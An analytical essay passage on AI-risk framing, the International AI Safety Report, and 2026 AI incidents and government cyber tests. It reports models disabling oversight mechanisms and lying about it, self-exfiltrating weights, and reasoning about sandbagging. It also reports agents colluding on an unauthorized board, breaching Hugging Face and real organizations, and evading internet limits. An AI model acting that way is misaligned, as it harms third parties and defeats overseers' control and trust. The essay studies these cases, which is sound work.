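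Content analyses have a similar problem. Oldenburg and Papyshev summarize one by Bareis and Katzenbach, who studied policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive but set out different paths for its development. If a shared story about the future strongly limited what governments could consider, their plans should have been more alike. Bakiner examined 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act and found that different kinds of organizations described the problem differently. Their views of AI may have shaped the rules they wanted, or they may have chosen the descriptions that best supported rules they already wanted.

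Britain is a better test than the United States of whether the new language reflected a new policy, because the same government was in power before and after it renamed the institute. In the United States, a new president took office between the commission's report and Vance's speech and changed both the language and the policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that the renamed British institute still worked on deceptive models and loss of control, as well as misuse, societal resilience and even bias. The name changed more than the work did, as one would expect if ministers wanted to please Washington, or to make the institute sound less like an obstacle to growth, without giving up research they thought useful.

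None of this rules out an effect of wording, which Kahneman and Tversky found in their disease experiment. But "an AI system could escape our control" and "China could overtake us" are different claims, so a person who changes their mind after hearing the second may be responding sensibly to new information. A fair experiment would give everyone the same facts about both dangers and vary only which danger came first and how strongly the text stressed it. Participants would then divide a fixed budget or choose between licensing developers, controlling exports and funding a national program. The Zurich experiments on distraction measured how worried people were, not which of these policies they would support.

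Such a study would need nearly 800 people, almost 400 in each of two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for licensing from 50% to 60%. Congress has only 535 members, and few would take part. There are more than 7,000 state legislators, and many have already voted on AI bills, so researchers could also check whether their answers matched their votes.

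## The International AI Safety Report and the attempt to avoid alarm, 2024 to 2026

While American officials turned from safety to competition with China, about thirty governments supported a report meant to describe the dangers of AI without recommending what to do about them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had commented on Britain's 2023 discussion paper, has chaired the report from the start. His team published an interim edition in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

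### Who controls the contents

At the Bletchley Park summit, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, according to the UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Britain, as host, commissioned the report from Bengio and provided a secretariat in its AI Safety Institute. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had 75 contributors. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), had more than 100.

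A team of writers led by Bengio drafts the text and has full discretion over it, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the result. Senior advisers, most of them academics, comment on the drafts, as does a panel nominated by governments and international organizations. The panel also helped set the scope of the interim edition. Its members include independent scientists and serving officials such as Saif Khan, the American member in 2024 and 2025, who worked for the Commerce Department.

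A government therefore cannot delete a finding it dislikes or insist on a more frightening one, which makes it hard to dismiss the report as official propaganda. The panel did comment on the text, however. Bengio had kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition, which gave them influence but not control. The UK government's statement that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" is therefore too strong.

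The International AI Safety Report also does not recommend specific policies. This protects it from one common form of the charge of alarmism, that the proposed remedy is disproportionate. Harris and colleagues had attracted at least as much criticism for their licensing plan as for their warning. The protection is incomplete, however, because the conclusion of the interim edition includes disputed advice about how to act under uncertainty. Bengio and his writers stated there that "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into addressing the risks. Arvind Narayanan, one of the senior advisers, rejected the precautionary principle in a book he co-wrote the same year.

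The report's rule of excluding benefits exposes it most to the charge of alarmism. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and his writers called the benefits of AI "vast" but placed them outside the scope, adding that good policy has to consider both sides. In terms of the decision rule, they gathered evidence about the probability *p* and the loss *L*, but not about the benefits that people would give up under a restriction, which are part of the cost *C*. A minister who agreed with the whole report could therefore still not know whether to act.

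### Loss of control in three editions

All three editions have a section on loss of control, so a reader can see how the description of that danger changed in less than two years.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI systems | No significant risk, by broad agreement | Not capable of undermining human control | Early signs of relevant abilities, below the level needed |
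| Experts' views of the likelihood | Implausible, likely, or low but worth considering because of the severity | Implausible, likely, or modest but worth attention because of the severity | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention because of the severity |
| Main evidence | Mathematical models and a few case studies | The same, plus tests of new models for relevant abilities | Laboratory experiments in which models evaded oversight |

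In 2024 the evidence was mostly theoretical. Some mathematical models support Harris and colleagues' argument that very capable AI agents would tend to seek power and resist being shut down. Bengio and his co-authors pointed out that most of this work assumes a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have considerable influence over the goals of real systems. They thought the available results under more realistic conditions supported the concern only weakly.

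Bengio and his writers repeated this criticism in 2025, but they also had new test results. An outside group that OpenAI had commissioned to test its o1 model reported that the model had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", or pursuing a goal by evading human oversight. The writers called such advances modest. In their most specific statement about timing, they wrote that if AI progressed extremely rapidly, nobody could rule out systems becoming capable of escaping control within several years, but that this was unlikely if progress was slower. Much of the dispute over the danger thus became a dispute over the speed of progress, on which experts disagreed just as much.

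By 2026, researchers had run experiments in which they told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. During a test, OpenAI's o3 model produced written reasoning about whether it was being tested and whether it should do badly on purpose.

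Bengio and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to tell whether the behavior seen so far would develop into a loss of control. The experiments took place in artificial settings, and the models typically failed in basic ways or were caught. AI agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Bengio and colleagues also gave more attention than before to another condition for loss of control, that people would have to deploy a dangerous system somewhere it could do harm, such as in a power grid or with permission to open accounts. Their evidence dates from before December 2025.

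Some changes of wording are harder to connect to evidence. In 2024 the writers reported that some people considered loss of control worth attention even though they thought it was "low-likelihood". In 2025 the writers changed this to "modest-likelihood" without explaining why. They also changed their description of a one-sentence statement, signed by several hundred researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They noted in 2024 that the statement did not explicitly refer to loss of control, but wrote in 2025 that loss of control was among the concerns that had led people to sign it. Both descriptions can be true, but the second presents the signatures as support for concern about loss of control.

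The 2026 report moved slightly in the other direction, as it no longer listed a separate group of experts who thought loss of control likely. Together, the changes don't amount to a steady increase in alarm. The description of the evidence changed much more than the description of the odds, as one would hope in a scientific review.

A more serious weakness is that none of the three sections indicates how many experts hold each view. Mowshowitz had made a similar objection to Harris and colleagues, who quoted three worried people out of 200. The text of the 2025 edition could have been the same whether 5 or 50 of its 96 contributors thought loss of control likely. An anonymous poll would have shown the difference. The interim edition argued that scientists' opinions cannot replace research. That is a good reason not to treat a poll as a measurement of the risk, but the report was already describing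 opinions, and a poll would have made the description more exact.

### The evidence dilemma

The central idea of the full editions is the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities can improve suddenly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect, so officials often have to decide before there is much evidence. Early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if officials wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared and it may be too late to prevent the harm.

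The 2025 International AI Safety Report was partly out of date on the day it appeared. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced test results for o3, which did far better than earlier models in programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a note under his own name, admitting that he was among the experts who had until recently thought one of these results out of reach. He asked people to read the risk assessments with the new results in mind, but said there was no information that could confirm or rule out major new risks.

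The 2025 edition describes two ways of reducing the dilemma. In the first, a company or government decides in advance which safeguards it will introduce if tests reveal a particular danger, so a restriction takes effect only when there is evidence for it. In the second, a developer has to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. If there is no evidence either way, the developer can release the model under the first approach but has to wait under the second.

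Both depend on good tests. Suppose that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test detects 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Officials who restricted only the flagged models would restrict 17 instead of all 100, and would miss two dangerous ones. If some dangerous models recognized the test and behaved well during it, the test might detect only 40% of them, and officials would miss six. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If this is making test results less reliable, it is also making it less safe to wait for evidence before acting.

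The dilemma describes the problem fairly, and people on either side can accept it. Casper and Bommasani, who had taken different positions in the academic quarrel over standards of proof, both helped write all three editions. But the dilemma offers no way to choose between the two mistakes, since that depends on how bad and how reversible each one is. In 2025 the writers said that acting too early might lead to measures that were "ineffective or unnecessary", but in 2026 they warned of measures that were "ineffective or even harmful" and that could become entrenched. Someone who fears hasty regulation more than a hasty release would find more support in the later edition.

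### Complaints about tone, scope and the chair

Members of the report's advisory panel who still disagreed with the interim edition could have their views printed at the end, and only Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member, did so. Bengio and his secretariat recorded Seoighe's concern that the tone was "excessively negative". He thought the language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might lead policymakers to take the report less seriously.

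Seoighe was objecting to the effect of the text rather than to its facts, and the interim edition already contained a partial answer, a statement that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. Bengio and his writers made the point more prominently in the key findings of the 2025 edition, warning that uncertainty "can evoke fatalism" and insisting that people's decisions would determine what happened. This seems to address Seoighe's complaint, though they did not mention him. A sentence of reassurance may do little to change the impression left by a long list of dangers, but this problem is hard for anyone writing about risk to solve.

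Only one of 32 panel members recorded a complaint, which is some evidence that the others were willing to accept the text. It is weaker evidence that they agreed with it, since many officials will accept a document they find imperfect to avoid a public quarrel. The contents lists of the later editions include no section for differing views.

Seoighe also asked for more on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and he called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Bengio promised more on the environment and unequal access to AI in the next edition, and the 2025 edition had a section on each. It also had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the market power of large companies.

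In 2026 Bengio and colleagues dropped all six of these sections and added one on human autonomy. They had narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They reasoned that the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is thinnest, and that other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel, were considering the broader harms. They still covered fraud, sexual images made without consent, and jobs.

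The change strengthens the complaint that present harms get too little room. Loss of control took up about 10 of the 96 pages on risks in 2025 and 8 of 52 in 2026, so its share rose from roughly 10% to 15% even though the section got shorter. The 2025 International AI Safety Report included the finding, for example, that language models respond differently to African American English than to standard American English. The 2026 edition has no section for such findings.

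The decision also fit poorly with the foreword by Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in India, which supported the report and hosted the 2026 summit. He wrote that AI safety in the global South was closely tied to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. The previous edition had given that subject its own section. Dividing the work between expert bodies is reasonable if officials read all the reports, but many will read one at most.

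Skeptics can also object to the chair, Bengio, who had warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Geoffrey Hinton, who joined the senior advisers for the full editions, had given the same warning. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, rejects the idea and is not among the listed contributors. Bengio also has a stake in one possible solution. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI systems designed to make predictions without pursuing goals of their own. The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists this kind of research among "potentially promising directions".

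In Bengio's defense, the contributors include people who disagree with him. Narayanan has been a senior adviser to every edition, and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with him, helped write both full editions. Bengio wrote in the interim edition that a balanced discussion of the risks had been especially important to him. In all three editions he approved the statement that some experts find loss of control implausible, which gives his claim some support. A chair's opinions are more likely to affect which subjects get a section than how any one sentence reads. The narrower scope of the 2026 edition is therefore better evidence for the skeptics than anything in the loss-of-control section, though the writers chose that scope after consulting widely.

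Someone who expects a catastrophe could make the opposite complaint, because drafting by consensus tends to remove the strongest claims. Bengio and his secretariat sought agreement among panel members from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The phrase "expert opinion varies greatly" would be accurate if a third of the experts thought loss of control likely, or if only three were worried, and readers couldn't tell which. Consensus drafting therefore doesn't clearly favor either side, but mainly makes the report less informative. As chair, Bengio could partly get around this by writing in his own name, as he did in his note about o3, without the whole group's agreement.

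### The missing American support

The countries and organizations that nominated panel members for the 2026 edition include China, Britain and the European Union, but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had given feedback on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. The administration gave no reason at the time, and the Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment.

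Officials had commented on drafts of the report, and they may have disliked something in the text. Or the administration might have stayed out whatever the text said. In January 2026 it had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* (2025) describes how the United States had earlier refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, stayed away from the launch of a UN dialogue on AI, and opposed other countries' approach at the Security Council. This pattern makes a general retreat from international cooperation the more likely explanation, but officials may also have objected to the contents.

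The US government's refusal to support the report has little bearing on whether the findings are right. Researchers at American universities, including Stanford, MIT and Princeton, continued to help write it. Governments that support the report nominate people to comment on it, but a disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent their views. TIME's *AI could reshape clinical trials and the business of pharma*, a newsletter with an item on the refusal, therefore overstated governments' role when it described the report as "cosigned" by 30 governments and organizations. The effect of the refusal is mostly practical. American officials have less reason to use a report that their government does not support, which matters because most of the leading AI companies are American.

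### A warning in February and a reassurance in October

People have used the report for opposite purposes. In February 2026 the TIME newsletter said it "warns of the dangers inherent in the breakneck pace of AI development". In the Substack post *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, equitablefutures accused the United States of refusing to back "the international scientific consensus" on the risks of AI. By contrast, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, on the legal blog Inside Privacy, stressed that AI models still performed unevenly, including on projects with many steps.

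In October, by contrast, a Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, cited the international report as one of three studies showing that scenarios in which AI exterminates humanity were "far from an expert consensus".

Both uses have some basis. The International AI Safety Report found that AI was improving quickly and that evidence for several risks was growing, so the newsletter was right to call it a warning. The Substack post was wrong to treat it as a consensus on all the risks, because the report recorded a deep disagreement about loss of control. The editors were right about that disagreement, but they then said that numerous technical analyses had "likewise" concluded that extinction threats were close to implausible. The word "likewise" suggests that the report had reached a similar conclusion, when it had attributed that view to some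 experts and the contrary view to others.

People can easily mistake a lack of consensus that something will happen for a consensus that it won't. Suppose half of the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the other half at 5%. The average is 2.55%, which is high enough to justify the costly measure in the earlier worked example. If only one expert in 100 held the higher estimate, the average would be about 0.15%, too low to justify it. There is no consensus in either case, so the editors and the worried readers could both have made a better argument if they had known what share of experts held each view.

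### Comparison with the climate panel and the UN panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has faced accusations of both alarmism and excessive caution for much longer. A chapter of its 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and critics treated the mistake as proof of alarmism. Other critics thought the panel too cautious because the sea-level projections in the same assessment left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow. Since one assessment can err in both directions, complaints from both sides do not show that a report is balanced.

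Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so a reluctant government can weaken a sentence but will find it hard to disown the summary afterward. The International AI Safety Report doesn't need any government's approval. This protects its wording but also makes it easy for a government to withdraw, as the United States did. Under the IPCC's rules, American officials might have stayed and demanded changes.

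The IPCC also defines its terms, so "likely" means at least a 66% chance. Bengio's writers gave no numbers for "likely", "low" or "modest" in their sections on loss of control, so two readers may understand the same sentence quite differently. Climate scientists can base such numbers on long temperature records and well-tested physical models, and nobody has anything comparable for loss of control. Bengio's writers could still have stated the range of probabilities each group of experts had in mind.

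The UN panel has since published its first report. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026 and contains an argument much like the evidence dilemma. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, so if the two reports agree about the risks, they will be less independent than reports from two separate institutions would normally be.

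## Incidents, official tests and renewed charges of alarmism in 2026

Until the end of 2025, researchers had seen AI models evade oversight mostly in experiments they had designed to test for it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without being told to. By December, British officials had found that two new models could take over a well-defended test network without human help. These events restarted the argument about alarmism, and this time some of those making the charge were in government.

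### Break-ins by AI agents

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, was attacked between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that it thought was closed.

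METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring worked. The known harm was the breach itself. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two writers on technology and the environment, adds that the agents violated instructions and covered up cheating.

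*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that Anthropic had found its models breaking into three real organizations, beginning in April, during tests that its staff had set up wrongly. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training and sent queries to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026), OpenAI stopped that training run and paused all other work in which its most capable models could use tools.

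OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, so neither of its incidents was the permanent loss of control that the official reports had discussed. But in July, OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible for the attack until a week after it ended.

### What the British institute found

Most public evidence from official testers in 2026 came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), because its American counterpart had stopped publishing. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the British science ministry (DSIT), summarized the institute's results up to December 2025. Models completed about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from under 9% in 2023. The length of some hacking tasks they could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months.

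In February AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). That length would grow 5.9-fold in a year at the new rate, compared with 2.8-fold at the old one. Two models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than even the faster trend predicted. They completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tasks could no longer measure how good the models were.

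AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks for practicing attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company that an attacker can take over by completing 32 steps. By May, Mythos Preview had done this in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Neither model succeeded by chance, but ten attempts are too few to rank them, because equally capable models would often differ by that much. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had managed that attack when AISI first tested GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

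Skeptics could reasonably reply that weakly defended companies were already easy to attack. In May, AISI said its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended systems. It spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately built way in. It published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

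Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut the twelfth short. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Twelve successes out of 12 suggest, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above 78% under the same conditions, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

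The test conditions favored the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards against hacking. The network had automated security software but no human defenders, and one standard protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though they still had no passwords. But nobody guided the models, and AISI thought a human helper or a bigger budget might have improved their results.

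The result also surprised the testers. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The official forecast underestimated the danger, but Engadget's headline exaggerated it, since five hours was the time of the fastest run and a typical run took three times as long.

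### Attacks on real organizations

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the government agency that advises organizations on computer security. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the test result a significant step up. But he said it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy. He said that only the urgency of his advice, such as fixing known weaknesses within hours and keeping tested backups, was new.

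ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that in November organizations told the agency about more attacks by criminals using AI than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may have come from people looking harder for signs of AI after the agency published guidance that month. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but the weaknesses the attackers used were not new, and the AI tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked.

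In late November an attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions, to take some services offline. Payments continued, and the department said it had no evidence that personal details had been compromised, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that it was "an AI-enabled attack". His office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026). Nobody has said publicly what the AI did or who was responsible, so the case is weak evidence about the danger of AI until investigators publish more.

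### Trump's answer and the White House accord

Many of the strongest warnings in 2026 came from people inside the AI industry. In September, the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the risk of mass extinction over the next ten years above 10%. More than 1,300 computer scientists called for the industry to slow down, according to Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

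When a reporter asked President Trump on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any." He was concerned about what would happen if the United States did not "win AI", and said the country was leading China "by a pretty good period". Ahmed (2026) reports in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* that Trump also called talk of AI risks a hoax.

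Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to the usual charge of alarmism. 证券时报's *白宫大动作，万亿赛道，传来重磅消息* (2026) recounts, in Chinese, an Axios interview in which he dismissed the warnings of extinction from prominent people in AI as alarmist and unhelpful. He complained that some of them described a danger without offering a solution. That complaint doesn't fit the executives well, because they had proposed slowing down. Bessent could still object that a slowdown was a bad solution, but that wouldn't address how likely the danger is.

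Sanger and Volz contrast Trump's answer with Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine", which held after the September 2001 attacks that a 1% chance of a nuclear attack by terrorists was enough to require action. The doctrine is a poor model because it ignores both the drawbacks of a measure and how much harm the measure would prevent. Trump's reply has the opposite fault, because he mentioned what America might lose by slowing down but gave no reason to think that the chance of extinction was negligible.

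On 29 September several technology companies signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their models could do, set up internal safety teams, work with outside auditors and create an independent committee to supervise those teams. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, so companies can leave it without legal penalty. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies later agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and to convene the committee by 31 January 2027. Nobody can yet judge whether the accord works.

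The administration is also preparing an official risk report. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The director, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The members include Bessent and Vice President Vance, who have both criticized what they see as excessive worry about AI, so the force seems unlikely to exaggerate the danger of extinction, though it could understate it.

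The force's name follows from Trump's 29 September order that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The American testing center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In earlier official reports, "superintelligence" meant a possible future system far more capable than people. Officials who apply the term to every chatbot will find it harder to discuss such a system.

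### The British response

At his party's conference in September, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said he took the industry's warnings seriously. "You have to harden and build your defenses," he told Ahmed, adding that testing was good "but clearly insufficient". He said he was much more focused on the risk of cyberattacks, but also worried about biological and chemical weapons and models that go beyond their instructions. He thought it took "quite significant and severe" logical leaps to turn these risks into a question of human survival.

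Stronger computer security would help against criminals, hostile states and misbehaving AI agents, so a government can justify paying for it without settling how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

Two months later Burnham went further, telling the parliamentary committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" because AI systems might soon build their successors without human control. He proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to ITPro, he relied on AISI's research, including its finding that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling ever faster. That finding is good evidence that models are getting better at hacking, but much less direct evidence that they will soon be able to improve themselves, which also requires good research ideas and a great deal of computing power.

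Parliament was meanwhile considering a bill that would require providers of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the House of Lords added a clause letting the government gather information when "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident, and that many people saw the Hugging Face attack as the reason. When a member of Parliament asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller complains that the clause leaves out near misses, in which an agent does something dangerous but causes no incident. Data on near misses would be among the most useful for judging whether the warnings are right.

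### Engineering faults or early warnings

Representative Josh Gottheimer called the Hugging Face attack "a real warning sign". The main alternative view came from an October Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times, which attributed the summer's incidents more to poor oversight and engineering faults than to mysterious new abilities. The editorial said developers could reduce such faults with known practices, such as better isolation of test systems and constant monitoring. It added that the attacks in the news had used traditional methods faster or more skillfully, and concluded that the incidents "argue for prudence more than panic".

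Much of the editors' argument is right. Anthropic's staff had set up their tests wrongly, and OpenAI's agents should never have been able to reach Hugging Face. The NCSC's account of real attacks also supports the editors, since the attackers used old weaknesses. Laboratory results gave less support to their claim about traditional methods. In December AISI reported that the models had devised new techniques to get through Zero Energy's defenses. The editors had sensibly qualified their conclusion with "so far at least".

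But an engineering fault can be consistent with the official warnings. In the State Department's report, Harris and colleagues had warned that competition would lead AI companies to neglect security and safety, so they would have expected careless engineering to make such an incident possible. METR thought the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. That resembles the boat-racing game in Harris and colleagues' earlier survey, in which an AI system collected points instead of finishing the race.

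The incidents also required both a fault and a capable agent. A weak model in a badly isolated test does no damage because it can't break in anywhere. A fault that was harmless in 2023 can therefore become dangerous by 2026 even if no one has become more careless.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a middle position. It sees little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, and it does not expect AI to develop interests of its own. But it argues that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, and that governments have to account for the real risks. Hugging Face suffered the same breach whether or not the agents had anything that could be called a motive. Volition matters more for predicting what agents will do next, because an agent that exploits a badly designed test may stop when someone fixes the test, while a system with a lasting goal might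 look for another way to reach it.

If known practices are enough, unauthorized actions should become rarer over the next few years as companies adopt those practices, even as models improve. Such actions should become more common or more serious despite better precautions if the official warnings are right. OpenAI's September incident happened about two months after the first, which is slight evidence against the more reassuring view, though OpenAI may not have had time to fix everything.

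The editors also wanted Congress to clarify who is liable for harm, fund more government testing, and require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and incidents confidentially. Casper and colleagues had asked for similar measures in 2025, so people who disagree about how alarmed to be can still support many of the same laws.

### AI as a magnifier of old threats

Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, bases his skepticism on the assessments of US intelligence agencies. He writes that the agencies are "far from immune to threat inflation" but that even they do not predict human extinction. According to him, they think AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there". He cites their 2026 Annual Threat Assessment and a Department of Homeland Security assessment that lists disinformation, cyberattacks, extremism, chemical and biological knowledge, and attempts to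 break AI's safety controls.

The passages he quotes from the 2026 assessment are less reassuring than his summary. In one, the agencies call it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines". In another, they say engineers must reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys certain applications widely. The references are brief and undramatic, but in them the agencies treat loss of control as something to prevent. This doesn't fit the claim that AI only magnifies older threats, though it doesn't support a claim that extinction is likely.

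Klippenstein's other official sources date from 2024. In one study, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, wrote that AI adds "entropy and chaos" to problems people already have. They added that existing systems could cause this chaos without superintelligence. Skeptics can cite this when arguing that superintelligence deserves less worry, but it also supports greater concern about ordinary AI.

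Britain's NCSC reaches a similar conclusion about computer security in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). It considers AI unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Faster, more efficient attacks can still do a great deal of harm. If criminals attempt ten times as many attacks and the same share succeed, there will be ten times as many victims, even if every attack uses an old method.

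### A sales pitch, a cartel or a distraction

Other critics focused on motives. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, called Coxon's warnings a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public" into accepting heavy regulation. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry. Ball's Prospect article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, presents extinction as a story the AI industry has imposed. In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) likens the fear of extinction to the reaction to the pandemic.

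Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, claims that AI companies want a cartel to save them from financial collapse. He also thinks AI is dangerous, but mainly because governments and companies could use it to control what people believe. The best evidence for his theory is the Bloomberg editorial's mention that the industry had asked for exemptions from antitrust law. Such exemptions would let competitors agree to limit what they build, as cartels do. But companies that sincerely wanted to slow down together would need the same exemptions, so the request doesn't reveal the motive.

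Some of the companies' behavior is hard to explain as a sales pitch. OpenAI withheld its latest model over safety concerns and lost sales as a result. Anthropic told regulators in a filing that its products might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though this is weaker evidence because companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves if investors sue. Technology executives also resist rules in private, according to Michael Garcia, a former federal cybersecurity official. He told Sanger and Volz that they call the president when they dislike a possible policy, and that this can stop it.

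Klippenstein applies the same suspicion to the skeptics, calling the dispute "a fight between two business models". In October 2023 Yann LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying", and Andrew Ng said large companies were manufacturing fear to avoid competing with open source. Klippenstein thinks they may be right about the motive, but he points out that LeCun and Ng are prominent advocates of open-weight models, which a licensing law would hurt most.

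The complaint about distraction also returned, aimed at technology executives. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI in warfare, while executives get rich. Sanger and Volz provide some evidence against this, at least in Washington. Lawmakers and their aides said that until September many members of Congress had thought about AI only in connection with the public's dislike of data centers, which suggests that this present harm had been getting more attention there than extinction.

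### New warnings and missing evidence

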